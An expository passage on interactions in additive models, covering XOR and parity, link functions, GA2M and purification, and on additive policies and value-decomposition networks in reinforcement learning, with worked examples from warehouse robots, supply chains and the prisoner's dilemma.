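For AND, the mean is 1/4 and each main effect is ±1/4. The variance of the table is 3/16 and each main effect contributes 1/16, so the sum explains two thirds of the variance. Both curves rise from not lifting to lifting, which is roughly the right guidance for each robot. But they also assign partial credit to a robot that lifts alone, even though the team gets no reward in that case.

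For XOR, the average outcome is 1/2 for every value of $x_1$ and for every value of $x_2$. Both curves are therefore flat, and their sum explains none of the variation in the outcome. Someone reading the plots would conclude that neither robot's choice matters, although each robot's choice fully determines the outcome once the other's is fixed.

Adding terms for pairs of inputs would repair both fits, but a model with pair terms can fail in the same way. Three-input parity is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1. If any two inputs are fixed, the third is equally likely to make the total odd or even, so the average is 1/2 for every pair of values. All three curves and all three pair terms are therefore flat, and the three-input term accounts for all the variance. For parity with $n$ inputs, every term that involves fewer than $n$ of them is flat.

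Parity is an extreme case, but any function of binary inputs can be written as a weighted sum of parities of subsets of those inputs. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) builds its decomposition from basic functions that are exactly these parities when the inputs are independent fair coin flips. An additive model keeps the parities of single inputs and drops those of two or more, so how much it loses depends on the function. In the paper's experiments on ordinary tabular data, main effects and pairwise interactions often captured most of a model's output. The experiments did not cover teams, where a task can be designed to require three agents to coordinate.

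### What a link function can absorb

An additive model with a link function predicts $h(a(x_1) + b(x_2))$, where $h$, the inverse of the link, converts the sum to the outcome scale. When $h$ is nonlinear, the predictions can have a nonzero mixed difference even though the model has no pair term. This happened on the probability scale with the warehouse robot's battery and distance curves.

An additive model with a monotone link function cannot produce a *crossover interaction*, in which changing one input reverses which value of the other is better. Suppose that $f(1,0) > f(0,0)$ but $f(1,1) < f(0,1)$, and that $f = h(a + b)$ for some $h$ that never decreases. The first inequality requires $a(1) + b(0) > a(0) + b(0)$, so $a(1) > a(0)$. The second requires $a(1) + b(1) < a(0) + b(1)$, so $a(1) < a(0)$. These cannot both be true. The proof assumes only that $h$ never decreases, so it covers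 the logit, the logarithm and a hard threshold. A decreasing $h$ leads to the same contradiction with the signs reversed. XOR and the narrow aisle are both crossovers, so an additive model cannot represent either one with any monotone link function. A mixer whose output can only rise with each agent's utility has the same limit.

If a two-by-two table has no crossover, an increasing link $g$ can remove the interaction. Suppose each input strictly changes the outcome, in the same direction whatever the other input is. We can then label the values so that 1 is always the better one, which makes $f(0,0)$ the lowest value and $f(1,1)$ the highest. An increasing $g$ can therefore send $f(0,0)$ to 0, the two middle values to positive numbers $u$ and $v$ in the same order, and $f(1,1)$ to $u + v$. On this scale the mixed difference is $(u+v) - u - v + 0 = 0$.

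The exact AND table is a borderline case because $x_1$ has an effect when $x_2 = 1$ but none when $x_2 = 0$. A strictly increasing link can't make these effects the same, since it keeps equal values equal and unequal values unequal. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) call such tables "borderline nonremovable" in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*. An additive model with a logit link can still approximate the table as closely as desired. With a constant of −15 and a contribution of 10 from each input that equals 1, the sums are −15, −5, −5 and 5, and the probabilities are 0.0000003, 0.007, 0.007 and 0.993. A policy that acts whenever the sum is positive reproduces AND exactly.

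With three or more values per input, the absence of crossovers no longer guarantees that a link can make the table additive, because the same link has to work for many smaller tables at once. For example, the table with rows (1, 3, 5), (3, 5, 7) and (5, 8, 9) rises along every row and column, but no link can make it additive. The repeated 3s and 5s would force both steps in each direction to be equal after the link is applied, and the link would then have to give 7 and 8 the same value.

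Whether a link function can remove an interaction also depends on the range of the inputs. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) discusses the product $x_1 x_2$ for inputs between 0 and 1, where taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum and removes the interaction. If the inputs can also be negative, increasing $x_1$ raises the product when $x_2$ is positive and lowers it when $x_2$ is negative, and no link function can remove this crossover.

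Psychologists learned this distinction from *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) but, according to Wagenmakers and colleagues, largely forgot it. Of the 66 significant two-by-two interactions in one ageing journal's 2008 volume, only four were crossovers. The rest were removable or borderline, so their meaning depended on the scale of measurement.

In one medical example, the estimated mixed difference changes sign with the scale. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, report relative risks of lung cancer of 21.7 for smokers, 10.2 for people exposed to asbestos and 43.1 for people with both, compared with 1 for people with neither. The mixed difference is +12.2 on this scale, which is within sampling error of zero, and −1.6 on the logarithmic scale. By contrast, one type of hormone therapy was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer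 in women of normal weight (relative risk 1.54) and a lower risk in obese women (0.67). No change of scale can remove that reversal. Berrington de González and Cox also warn against counting only reversals as interactions, because this would overlook important differences in the size of an effect.

### Interactions that correlation disguises

When inputs are correlated, a sum of curves can imitate an interaction on the data at hand. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and that the outcome is $x_1 x_2$. If $\rho = 0$, both curves are flat. Otherwise the best additive fit is

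$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2) + \text{constant},$$

and it explains a share $4\rho^2/(1+\rho^2)^2$ of the variance. That is 64% at a correlation of 0.5 and 99% at 0.9.

The plots would show two U-shaped curves, and the test error would be tiny. But at $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = -2$, a combination that almost never occurs when the correlation is 0.9, the sum predicts about +3.9, while the true value is −4.

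*Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) reports the effect in an experiment on choosing relevant inputs. Two inputs mattered only through their product. A purely additive learner detected both well when they were strongly correlated, and less well when reshuffling the inputs weakened the correlation. Under strong correlation, the learner is useful to someone who only wants a list of relevant inputs, but its curves misdescribe how those inputs work.

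Correlation can also cause the opposite mistake, making an irrelevant input seem to interact because it varies with one that does. *SAILS* (2026) tests a method for this problem on simulated functions with known interactions. The method correctly classed a noise input as non-interacting even though it was strongly correlated with the input under study. It raised slightly more false alarms when the function contained interactions among more than two inputs.

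### Adding pair terms: GA²M and FAST

Lou and colleagues proposed to keep the curves and add a limited number of terms for pairs:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j) \in S} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j),$$

where $S$ is a selected set of pairs. They call the model GA²M. A person can still look at each pair term, as a heat map with one input along each side and colour for the contribution.

The difficulty is choosing $S$, since 100 inputs already form 4,950 pairs. Their search procedure, FAST, works on what the curves leave unexplained:

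1. Fit an additive model with one-input curves only, and compute its residuals.
2. For a pair of inputs, cut the range of each at one point, which divides the plane into four quadrants.
3. Predict the residuals in each quadrant by their mean, and record the squared error.
4. Try all combinations of cuts and keep the lowest error as the pair's score.
5. Rank all pairs by score and fit full pair terms for the best ones, leaving the curves as they are.

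To avoid rereading the data for every combination of cuts, FAST first sorts each input's values into $b$ bins and stores running totals of the residuals. Once it has the total for one quadrant, it gets the other three by subtraction. Evaluating a pair then takes on the order of $b^2 + N$ operations for $N$ examples, and Lou and colleagues found that about eight bins worked best. On a simulated function with 10,000 examples and 11 true pairs, FAST ranked 10 of them at the top in about ten seconds, including the time to fit the curves. The most accurate competing method found all 11 but took almost a week.

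On ten real datasets, the pair terms reduced the additive model's error by an average of 16% in the regression tasks and 19% in the classification tasks. Random forests, which can represent interactions of any order, reduced it by 17% and 21%. The reductions varied widely between datasets. In a letter-recognition task the error rate fell from 17.8% to 8.6%, while in a particle-physics task it fell only from 28.8% to 28.2%.

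However, these models contained up to 1,000 pair terms, which is more heat maps than anyone will read. The results show that pairs are often enough for accuracy, but not that a number of pairs small enough to read would be. Lou and colleagues suggest ranking the terms by the standard deviation of their contributions, so that a reader can start with the most important ones.

*Explainable boosting machines*, the widely used version of GA²M built from boosted trees, also fit the curves first and the pairs afterwards. Neural versions choose pairs in other ways. Zhang and colleagues describe one that estimates second derivatives of a trained network, which is close to measuring the mixed difference directly, and another that checks for dependence between the parameters of two inputs' networks.

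Correlated inputs can make FAST propose false pairs because it scores each pair in isolation. Lou and colleagues made an irrelevant input correlate with one input of a pair that truly interacts, and FAST proposed a false pair containing the irrelevant input. When they fitted all the proposed pairs together, the false pair's weight shrank quickly.

A search needs less computation if it first picks out single inputs that seem relevant and then tests only pairs among those. In *Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions*, Hung, Lin and Calhoun (2025) base such a method on what they call the effect footprint, the trace that an interaction leaves in the average outcome given one of its inputs. Neither the XOR of two fair coin flips nor the product of two independent inputs that average zero leaves a footprint. Hung and colleagues consider such symmetry rare in practice because real inputs are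 correlated and lopsided.

That is plausible for the brain-imaging data they have in mind, but less plausible for teams. Two identical robots that explore by flipping fair coins, with one parcel between them, produce exactly the XOR table. FAST would find this pair because the quadrant means differ, but it would miss three-input parity, where the residuals average zero in every quadrant of every pair.

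### Purifying the pair terms

Pair terms create a new kind of ambiguity, on top of concurvity. For any function $h$,

$$f_1(x_1) + f_{12}(x_1,x_2) = \big[f_1(x_1) - h(x_1)\big] + \big[f_{12}(x_1,x_2) + h(x_1)\big],$$

so a main effect can move into the heat map, in whole or in part, without changing a single prediction. A model of the heavy crate could have flat curves and a heat map with a 1 in one corner. It could also have curves of ±1/4 and a heat map of ±1/4. In the first version lifting has no main effect, and in the second it has a clear one.

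Lengerich and colleagues resolve this by *purification*. They define a pure interaction as variation that no smaller set of inputs can explain, and move everything else out of the pair term. In the heat map with a 1 in the corner where both inputs are 1, the row for $x_1 = 1$ contains 0 and 1, so its mean is 1/2. The algorithm subtracts 1/2 from that row and adds it to the curve for $x_1$. The columns now have means of −1/4 and +1/4, which move to the curve for $x_2$. The curve for $x_1$ has a mean of 1/4, which moves to the constant. The heat map now holds +1/4 where the inputs agree and −1/4 where they differ, and both curves are ±1/4, as in the functional ANOVA. With unequal weights the procedure may need several passes, but the remaining impurity shrinks exponentially.

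After purification, AND and OR have the same main effects, and their interactions are the same size. Lengerich and colleagues call the two interactions identical, though the signs are opposite in their own formulas.

Purification can change real plots substantially. In a boosted-tree model of Californian house prices, the unpurified heat map of latitude and longitude showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this artefact of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas. In a model of deaths in intensive care, purification barely changed the curve for age when the model had fitted its curves before its pairs. Even with that order, it noticeably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, which took part in many interactions.

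Purification needs a weight for each combination of inputs, because "mean" in the procedure is a weighted mean. In the narrow aisle, suppose that B fetches with probability $q$, independently of A. The main effect of A's fetching rather than waiting is

$$3(1-q) - 2q = 3 - 5q.$$

A's main effect is +2 if B fetches 20% of the time, +0.5 at 50% and −1 at 80%. The aisle and the mixed difference of −5 are the same in all three cases. A's purified curve can therefore change sign while B is learning, even if A and the warehouse stay the same. In a team, an agent's main effect depends on its teammates' current habits as well as on the agent itself.

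### Dependent inputs and missing combinations

The explicit formulas above fail when the inputs depend on each other. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) notes that independence makes all the terms uncorrelated, and that realistic correlations generally destroy this property. Giles Hooker's 2007 version therefore requires only that each term be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own inputs. A pair term then contains nothing that either of its inputs could explain alone, but two main effects may correlate with each other. The decomposition is still unique if every combination of inputs can occur.

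The decomposition was long hard to compute, because purification requires the distribution of the inputs and an analyst usually has only a sample. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) estimates it for a boosted-tree model or random forest directly from a sample, by solving a least-squares problem for each tree. A pair term is zero whenever lower-order terms are enough. Ferrere and colleagues' first paper gives an exact solution for categorical inputs, such as agents' discrete actions, and their later paper extends the construction to continuous inputs.

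The categorical method also works when some combinations never occur, but then several decompositions fit, and the paper favours the simplest. For the log in which the robots never make the same choice, the simplest decomposition has no interaction in either aisle, so purification can't recover the narrow aisle's interaction.

### The cost of explaining a decision

Some questions about an additive model are hard to answer even without pair terms. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, study how the computing time for various explanations grows with the number of inputs. One such explanation is the smallest set of inputs whose current values guarantee the decision, whatever values the others take. If each input has only a few possible values, this set is easy to find. One calculates how much changing each input could reduce support for the decision, then fixes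 the inputs with the largest possible reductions until the others cannot reverse the decision. If the inputs are continuous and the curves are neural networks or boosted trees, the problem is intractable in the worst case, because finding the lowest point of even one curve can be intractable.

Other explanations become hard to compute when the sum is turned into a yes-or-no decision. Shapley values divide a prediction among the inputs by averaging each input's contribution over every possible order of adding the inputs. Bassan and colleagues show that they are quick to compute for a numerical prediction from inputs that each take few values, since the sum splits into separate problems. For a yes-or-no decision, computing them is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a class of counting problems for which nobody expects a fast general method. The threshold that produces the decision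 makes each input's effect depend on the other inputs, which is also how it let a plain sum reproduce AND.

A policy that picks one of two actions by the sign of a sum makes a decision of this kind. Its curves show exactly how much the battery reading adds to the sum, but whether that reading can ever change the action depends on which totals the other inputs can reach. For discrete inputs, that question is intractable in general too. Rounding the contributions to a coarse grid makes the Shapley values tractable again when each input has few values. Bassan and colleagues leave open how much harder these problems become once the model has pair terms.

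## An additive policy for one agent

An additive model can serve directly as an agent's policy. If the action is a quantity, such as the number of units to order, the policy is

$$a(x) = \beta + \sum_j f_j(x_j),$$

and the agent clips the result to whatever range of actions is possible. The curves have the same units as the action, so a curve at +5 adds five units to the order. If the agent chooses among several distinct actions, each action $k$ has its own score and its own set of curves, and a *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

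$$F_k(x) = \beta_k + \sum_j f_{jk}(x_j), \qquad \pi(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{F_k(x)}}{\sum_l e^{F_l(x)}}.$$

With two actions, only the difference between their scores matters, so the softmax reduces to the logit model of the robot that fetches or waits.

### Reading the curves

With three or more actions, an action can become less likely even as its own curve rises. Suppose the robot can fetch, wait or recharge, and at 20% charge all three scores are equal, so each action has a probability of 1/3. At 80% charge, the battery curve for fetching is higher by 2, the one for waiting is higher by 1, and the one for recharging is unchanged. The probabilities are now 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The robot waits less often because the curve for fetching rises more than the curve for waiting.

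*Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2018) proves that adding the same function of an input to that input's curves for all the actions leaves every probability unchanged, because the same factor appears in the numerator and denominator of the softmax and cancels. The paper plots six models with three classes and one input that make identical predictions, even though the curves all rise in one model, all fall in another and oscillate in a third. Only differences between actions have a fixed meaning. The difference $f_{jk} - f_{jl}$ is what input $j$ contributes to the log-odds of action $k$ against action $l$.

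To fix this, they choose the added function so that each curve rises and falls with the average log-probability of its class and is otherwise as smooth as possible. They tried this on a model of infant deaths in the United States. In the usual plots, which compare each cause of death with survival, the risk from all eleven causes seemed to fall as birthweight rose to 3 kg. The adjusted curves showed that the smallest babies were less likely than others to die in accidents. But the averages depend on the available examples, which for a policy are the states the agent visits. Moving the robot to another warehouse can therefore change its adjusted curves without changing its policy.

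With a third action, an additive policy can also make its use of one action an exclusive-or of two inputs, which is impossible with only two actions. Let $x_1$ be 1 if there is a parcel in the left bay and 0 otherwise, and define $x_2$ the same way for the right bay. Suppose the robot scores waiting as 0.5, taking the small cart as $x_1 + x_2$ and taking the large cart as $2(x_1 + x_2) - 1.5$, and chooses the action with the highest score. It waits if there are no parcels, takes the small cart for one and takes the large cart for two. Its use of the small cart is therefore an exclusive-or of the two inputs, although every score is a plain sum. The choice between any two of the actions still cannot contain a crossover interaction.

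Subject to these cautions, an additive policy is easy to inspect. A step in a curve marks a threshold, a level stretch at the end marks saturation, and a curve that is flat throughout (or, under a softmax, the same for every action) means the policy ignores that input. But a threshold in a curve need not be a threshold for the action, because the action depends on all the curves together. In the first warehouse example, fetching becomes more likely than waiting when the battery curve exceeds 0 if the parcel is 30 metres away, but when it exceeds −2 if the parcel is 5 metres away. Together, the battery and distance curves show how much extra charge offsets a longer distance, and therefore the charge at which the robot switches from waiting to fetching.

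### One controller for three stages

In 2023, Siems and colleagues trained an additive policy from scratch to run their simulated supply chain. A retailer orders from a supplier, which orders from a second supplier with unlimited goods. Customers ask for 20 units per step on average, deliveries take time, and the reward is the retailer's revenue minus the cost of holding stock at all three stages. One controller sets all three orders, so each of its 33 inputs has three curves, one per order, for a total of 99.

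Training used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard trial-and-error algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO also trains a second network to estimate future reward. That network was not additive, but it is not used to choose actions, so the curves still describe the whole policy.

Siems and colleagues trained 20 agents with an additive policy and 20 with an ordinary network, using different random seeds. They ran each agent 50 times for 60 steps and averaged the middle half of each type's 1,000 totals. The additive policy scored 792.69 (interval 780 to 805) and the ordinary network 730.27 (709 to 750), so the intervals do not overlap. A large enough ordinary network can represent any additive policy, so the gap probably reflects how easily each type trains.

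The task may also suit a sum. The traditional solution is a base-stock rule, which in its common form orders whatever is needed to bring the stock, including goods in transit, up to a fixed level $S$:

$$\text{order} = \max\Big(0,\; S - \text{stock} - \sum \text{recent orders not yet delivered}\Big).$$

Apart from the cut-off at zero, this is an additive model with linear terms. Siems and colleagues noticed that their agent's profits rose and fell as if it were letting stocks run down and then refilling them, much as a base-stock rule would. They thought such a rule might well be optimal for such a simple supply chain.

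Averaged over the 20 agents, the retailer's order depended most on the stock held by the retailer and its supplier. The order at the far end of the chain depended mainly on earlier orders and hardly at all on current stocks, perhaps because earlier orders indicate what is still on its way. For one of the agents, Siems and colleagues also plotted three curves that relate the retailer's order to past orders. The retailer's order was usually between 0 and 15 units but occasionally jumped to as many as 60. These jumps were driven mainly by the retailer's previous order. A large previous order raised the next one, until the curve levelled off. A large order seven steps earlier at the next stage lowered the retailer's order. The researchers suggest that a large recent order signals unmet demand, and that ordering less after a large older order helps avoid overstocking.

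These explanations are plausible, but past orders determine current stocks, so concurvity could allow another of the 20 agents to behave much the same with different curves. Siems and colleagues also could not tell from the curves whether the agent was following stock thresholds, a schedule or some other rule. Each curve shows how an input affects the next order, but that order then changes the stocks and is itself an input for the next ten steps, so one has to run this loop to find out what it does over time.

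Both kinds of agent had trained on runs of 60 steps. When Siems and colleagues extended the runs to as many as 420 steps, only the ordinary network stayed profitable. They suspect that a stable policy needs interactions between inputs, but they call this speculative and did not test it. Adding pair terms to the additive policy and repeating the long runs would test it. Another possible cause is that stocks drift to levels that did not occur in training, where the additive policy's curves were never fitted.

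A second set of experiments added a sudden, temporary surge in demand halfway through the run. Both kinds of agent, trained without surges, handled it about equally well. The additive policy still scored higher than the ordinary network, with 727 against 630 when the surge doubled demand and −27 against −126 when it multiplied demand by five. The researchers then trained new agents with surges. Both kinds performed worse than before, even during surges, and the additive policy declined more. It scored 320.81 against the ordinary network's 605.72 with normal demand, and 117 against 452 when demand doubled. These figures come from only five seeds. Missing interactions might explain why the additive policy declined more, but they cannot explain why the ordinary network, which can represent interactions, also got worse.

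### A policy short enough to write down

Singh, Marouani and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Load Balancing using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, trained an additive policy to divide data traffic between a small private link and a larger Internet link. The policy takes ten measurements, such as the delay and packet loss on each link, and passes each through a spline curve. The sum of the results, clipped to between −1 and 1, sets the target split, with higher values directing more traffic to the private link.

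The researchers trained one version to maximise throughput and another to minimise packet loss. Over 100 test episodes the additive policy's average reward was −6.27 in the first case and −13.28 in the second, compared with −6.28 and −13.13 for an ordinary network. These gaps are tiny next to the variation between episodes. For the throughput version they then replaced the curves with simple formulas and dropped those that contributed little. With rounded coefficients, the result is

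$$a \approx 1.3 - 0.2\lambda - 0.4\lambda_i - 0.33\,(1 + 0.9\,\Delta\lambda)^2 + 0.094\,(0.6 + 10 d_i)^2 - 0.94\, l_i.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the total demand, $\Delta\lambda$ is its latest change, and $\lambda_i$, $d_i$ and $l_i$ are the demand, delay and loss on the Internet link. When all inputs are zero, the formula gives 1.0, so all traffic goes over the private link. Rising demand shifts traffic to the Internet link, and delay on that link shifts it back. The formula on its own scored −6.31.

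The last term looks wrong because it sends more traffic to the Internet link when that link is losing packets. Singh and colleagues point out that losses in their simulation stay below about 0.15, so the term never moves the target by more than about 0.14. Concurvity may explain the sign. A full queue causes both delay and loss, so training can produce a delay curve that is a little too steep and a loss curve that offsets the excess.

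They also searched for a formula that imitates the ordinary network. The one they found contains an interaction, in which the effect of delay on the private link depends on how busy the Internet link is. It scored −6.29, so a sum of curves was enough for this task.

### Copies of another policy

In both experiments, the additive model was the agent from the start. In *policy distillation*, researchers instead train an ordinary deep network first and then fit a simpler model to its recorded actions. If the simpler model is additive, its curves describe that model exactly, but they may not describe the original network.

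*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) describes such a copy for an offshore wind farm. When the grid has too much power, the farm can save money by producing less than it scheduled, but it learns the final price only after each 15-minute period. In simulations with Belgian data, a deep controller cut the cost of deviating from the schedule by 93%. An additive copy with curves for all five inputs and heat maps for all ten pairs cut it by 89%, and a simple rule with two price thresholds cut it by 54%.

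The copy's price curve is mostly as expected, with the farm reducing output when the price is negative and raising it when the price is positive. But the curve dips sharply between −150 and −200 euros per megawatt-hour, where the farm cuts output more than it does at even lower prices. The deep controller did the same. Bruninx and colleagues found that prices in this band are more likely to stay negative until the period ends. Their suggested explanation is that other producers wait for still lower prices before they react, which reduces the risk of everyone overreacting together.

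Another curve was misleading. It raised the farm's output if the farm had already produced more than scheduled in the current period, and lowered it if the farm had produced less. That makes sense when the farm has been holding back on purpose and should continue. But a shortfall can also come from a bad wind forecast, in which case the curve would prolong it regardless of what the grid needed. The researchers replaced the curve with a heat map that combines the accumulated deviation with the estimated forecast error. Their final model has one curve and six heat maps, each of which an expert can justify. It cut costs by 82%, a smaller reduction than before the simplification.

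The final model accounts for only 57% of the variance in the deep controller's actions, so it is a weak explanation of that controller, though it is a fully readable replacement. Part of its performance comes from giving more weight to valuable decisions during fitting, which lowered the remaining cost by almost 8% without improving the match to the original. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) applies a similar idea to softmax regression, an additive model whose curves are straight lines, and weights each action by how much better it is than the original policy's average in that state.

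Small errors also lead copies into states that the original never visited, where they have no examples to follow. To deal with this, Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, let the copy control a simulated four-legged robot for a growing share of the time while they recorded what the original would have done. Their additive models with pair terms matched the originals closely, with $R^2$ between 0.96 and 0.99 for four gaits. When the copies controlled the robot alone, they earned 2% to 7% more reward than the originals in three of the gaits.

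Acero and Li remark that one of their heat maps resembles a signed exclusive-or. It adds a positive amount $c$ when a leg joint's last target angle was positive and its current angle is negative, $-c$ in the opposite case, and roughly zero when the signs agree. The mixed difference of this pattern is $0 - c - (-c) + 0 = 0$, so there is no interaction at the level of signs. Two curves could replace the heat map, one adding $c/2$ when the target is positive and $-c/2$ when it is negative, and the other doing the reverse for the current angle. The term may just measure how far the joint lags behind its target. Purification would have moved the pattern into the two curves, where a reader could see this.

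ReShap, the method of Qian and colleagues, copies each trained agent into a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression. It also uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input matters to the agent, but does not use these estimates to fit the three models.

The linear and logistic regressions are both additive, but they performed very differently. The linear regression predicts the action's number and rounds it. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine, so when the agent is about equally likely to fire left or right, the linear regression fires the main engine. Its copy of the agent trained with PPO crashed and earned −258% of the original's return. The logistic regression, which gives each action its own score, kept 99.1%. In the two Atari games, it kept between 74% and 107%, excluding agents that always took the same action,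 while the linear regression earned almost nothing in RoadRunner, which has 18 actions. The linear regression therefore failed because of how it coded the actions, not because it was additive.

A reader can interpret the equations only if the inputs also have a clear meaning. The lander's inputs are physical quantities, so each coefficient means something. For the Atari games, a neural network first condenses the screen into 16 numbers, which Qian and colleagues acknowledge have no explicit meaning. An equation such as "add 0.27 times feature 13" is simple, but a reader learns nothing about the game from it.

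### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much an additive copy of a policy can differ from the original. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects alone gets 5 while the other gets 0. When the game repeats, a *memory-one* strategy bases each move only on the previous round. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* represents such a strategy as four probabilities of cooperating, one for each combination of the player's own last move and its partner's. The strategy is therefore a policy with two yes-or-no inputs, and there are 16 such strategies if every probability is 0 or 1.

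Three of them are well known. *Tit-for-tat* copies the partner's last move, as *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* explains. *Grim trigger* cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round. *Win-stay-lose-shift* repeats its last move if that move gave a high payoff and otherwise switches. The table lists their probabilities of cooperating, the mixed difference, and how much of the variation the best additive fit explains when all four situations are equally common.

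| Own last move | Partner's last move | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay-lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Mixed difference** | | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Variation explained by a sum** | | 100% | 67% | 0% |

Tit-for-tat is additive. The curve for the partner's move steps from 0 to 1, and the curve for the agent's own move is flat, which correctly shows that the policy does not depend on that move. Grim trigger is a logical AND. A plain sum distorts it, but an additive policy with a logit link can approximate it as closely as desired.

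For win-stay-lose-shift, the best additive fit is a constant 1/2. Both curves are flat, so the strategy looks like a coin flip that ignores both inputs, but it is deterministic and either input can reverse its choice. Two players who use win-stay-lose-shift and begin by cooperating each earn 3 per round, while two who flip coins each earn 2.25 on average.

Of the 16 strategies, six are additive as they stand and eight more become so, at least approximately, with a logit link. The only exceptions are win-stay-lose-shift and its exact opposite, and win-stay-lose-shift is an important one. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes it as particularly powerful, able to beat tit-for-tat in evolutionary tournaments. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) examines players who take turns learning the best reply to each other.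 It finds that three of the 16 strategies can form an equilibrium in which both players use the same one: always defecting, which has no interaction, and grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift, which both do.

In practice, a copy learns from recorded games, where the four situations are not equally common. Suppose two players use win-stay-lose-shift and each accidentally makes the wrong move 1% of the time. After a slip, both defect once and then return to cooperation. About 96% of rounds therefore follow mutual cooperation, 2% follow mutual defection, and 1% follow each of the two one-sided defections. The best additive fit to the intended moves predicts cooperation with probability 0.99 after mutual cooperation, 0.80 after either one-sided defection, and 0.60 after mutual defection. Its curves look like those of a forgiving player who cooperates slightly less after any defection, but the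 real strategy always cooperates after mutual defection and never after a one-sided defection.

If the copy takes whichever move is more likely, it always cooperates. It then agrees with the original in 98% of rounds, but a partner who always defects could exploit the copy in every round and the original only in every other round. As with ReShap's lander, a high rate of agreement on familiar states does not guarantee similar results.

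An agent whose policy is additive cannot play win-stay-lose-shift, whatever monotone link it uses. It would have to learn a different strategy, which its curves would describe correctly, and any loss would appear in its reward. When an additive model instead summarises a deep network that plays win-stay-lose-shift, the plots omit an interaction that is still present in the network's behaviour. Adding either a two-by-two heat map or an input that records whether the players' last moves matched would let the agent play the strategy and let the summary show it. With longer memories, pairwise terms may not be enough. A strategy that remembers two rounds has four inputs, and if it cooperates whenever an even number of those four moves were defections, every curve and heat map in the best fit will be flat when all histories are equally common.

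## One value term per agent

An additive policy splits up one agent's observation, whereas a *value-decomposition network* (VDN), introduced by Sunehag and colleagues, splits up the team's joint action by agent. It adds one term per agent to get the team's value, $Q_{tot} = \sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)$. In a given situation, an agent's term consists of one number for each action it could take. These numbers are easy to read, but their meaning depends on how they were learned.

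### Learning from the team reward

The environment rewards only the team, so no agent's term has a target of its own. Training works on the sum:

1. The agents act, mostly by taking their own highest-scoring actions and sometimes at random, and a memory called the *replay buffer* stores each step.
2. For a stored step with reward $r$ and next histories $h'$, the target is $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{tot}(h',a')$. An older copy of the networks supplies the second part, so that the target does not shift with every update.
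3. Gradient descent adjusts all the agents' networks together to reduce the squared difference between $Q_{tot}$ and $y$.
4. Every so often, the current networks replace the older copy.

Amato points out that finding the maximum in step 2 takes little computation because each agent's term can be maximised separately. For six agents with three actions each, that means comparing 18 scores instead of 729 joint actions.

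Every term in the sum receives the same correction. If two agents' terms are 4 and 3 and the target is 9, the error of 2 pushes both up equally, whichever agent earned the reward. The terms separate only over many steps, as each agent's action occurs alongside different actions by its teammates. According to *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023), VDN thus credits an agent based on how well its own state and action predict the team's return. An agent can therefore get credit for an action that predicts the return but doesn't cause it.

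Sunehag and colleagues tested the method on seven two-agent maze tasks, with ten training runs for each architecture. The agents see only a few squares around them. In the game Fetch, the team scores 3 points when either agent picks up an item and 5 when that agent drops it off at the base. Architectures that summed the agents' values did much better than both agents that learned separately from the team reward and a single network that controlled both agents. But they still had the lazy agent problem in a version of Fetch with one narrow corridor, unless the agents shared their network weights. Sharing weights caused problems in another game, Checkers, where one agent's rewards were ten times as large as the other's.

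The paper also plots both terms over a game of Fetch. Each agent's term generally rises shortly before that agent's own pickups and drop-offs, although training never used information about which agent had scored. This is good evidence that the terms can be meaningful, but it comes from one game in which a single agent causes each reward.

The agents' limited view probably helped too. If both agents could see everything, training could shift value between their terms differently in each situation, so a rise in agent 1's term could reflect agent 2's contribution. When agent 1 cannot see agent 2's drop-off, its term has little information that could produce such a rise.

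### Why the agents can choose separately

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, gave the individual-global-max requirement (IGM) its name and formal definition. Applied to the learned joint value, it is

$$\arg\max_{a} Q_{tot}(h,a) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1,a_1),\; \dots,\; \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n,a_n)\Big).$$

A sum of one value term per agent is always highest when each agent takes its own highest-scoring action. From any joint action, switching agent 1 to its highest-scoring action cannot lower the total, because no other term contains agent 1's action. The same is true for each other agent in turn. Once all have switched, the total is at least as high as it was at the start, whatever the starting joint action, so no joint action has a higher total.

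IGM guarantees that if each agent picks the action with its own highest value, the resulting joint action maximizes $Q_{tot}$. But $Q_{tot}$ may estimate the team's reward incorrectly, and if it ranks a bad joint action first, the agents will choose that action.

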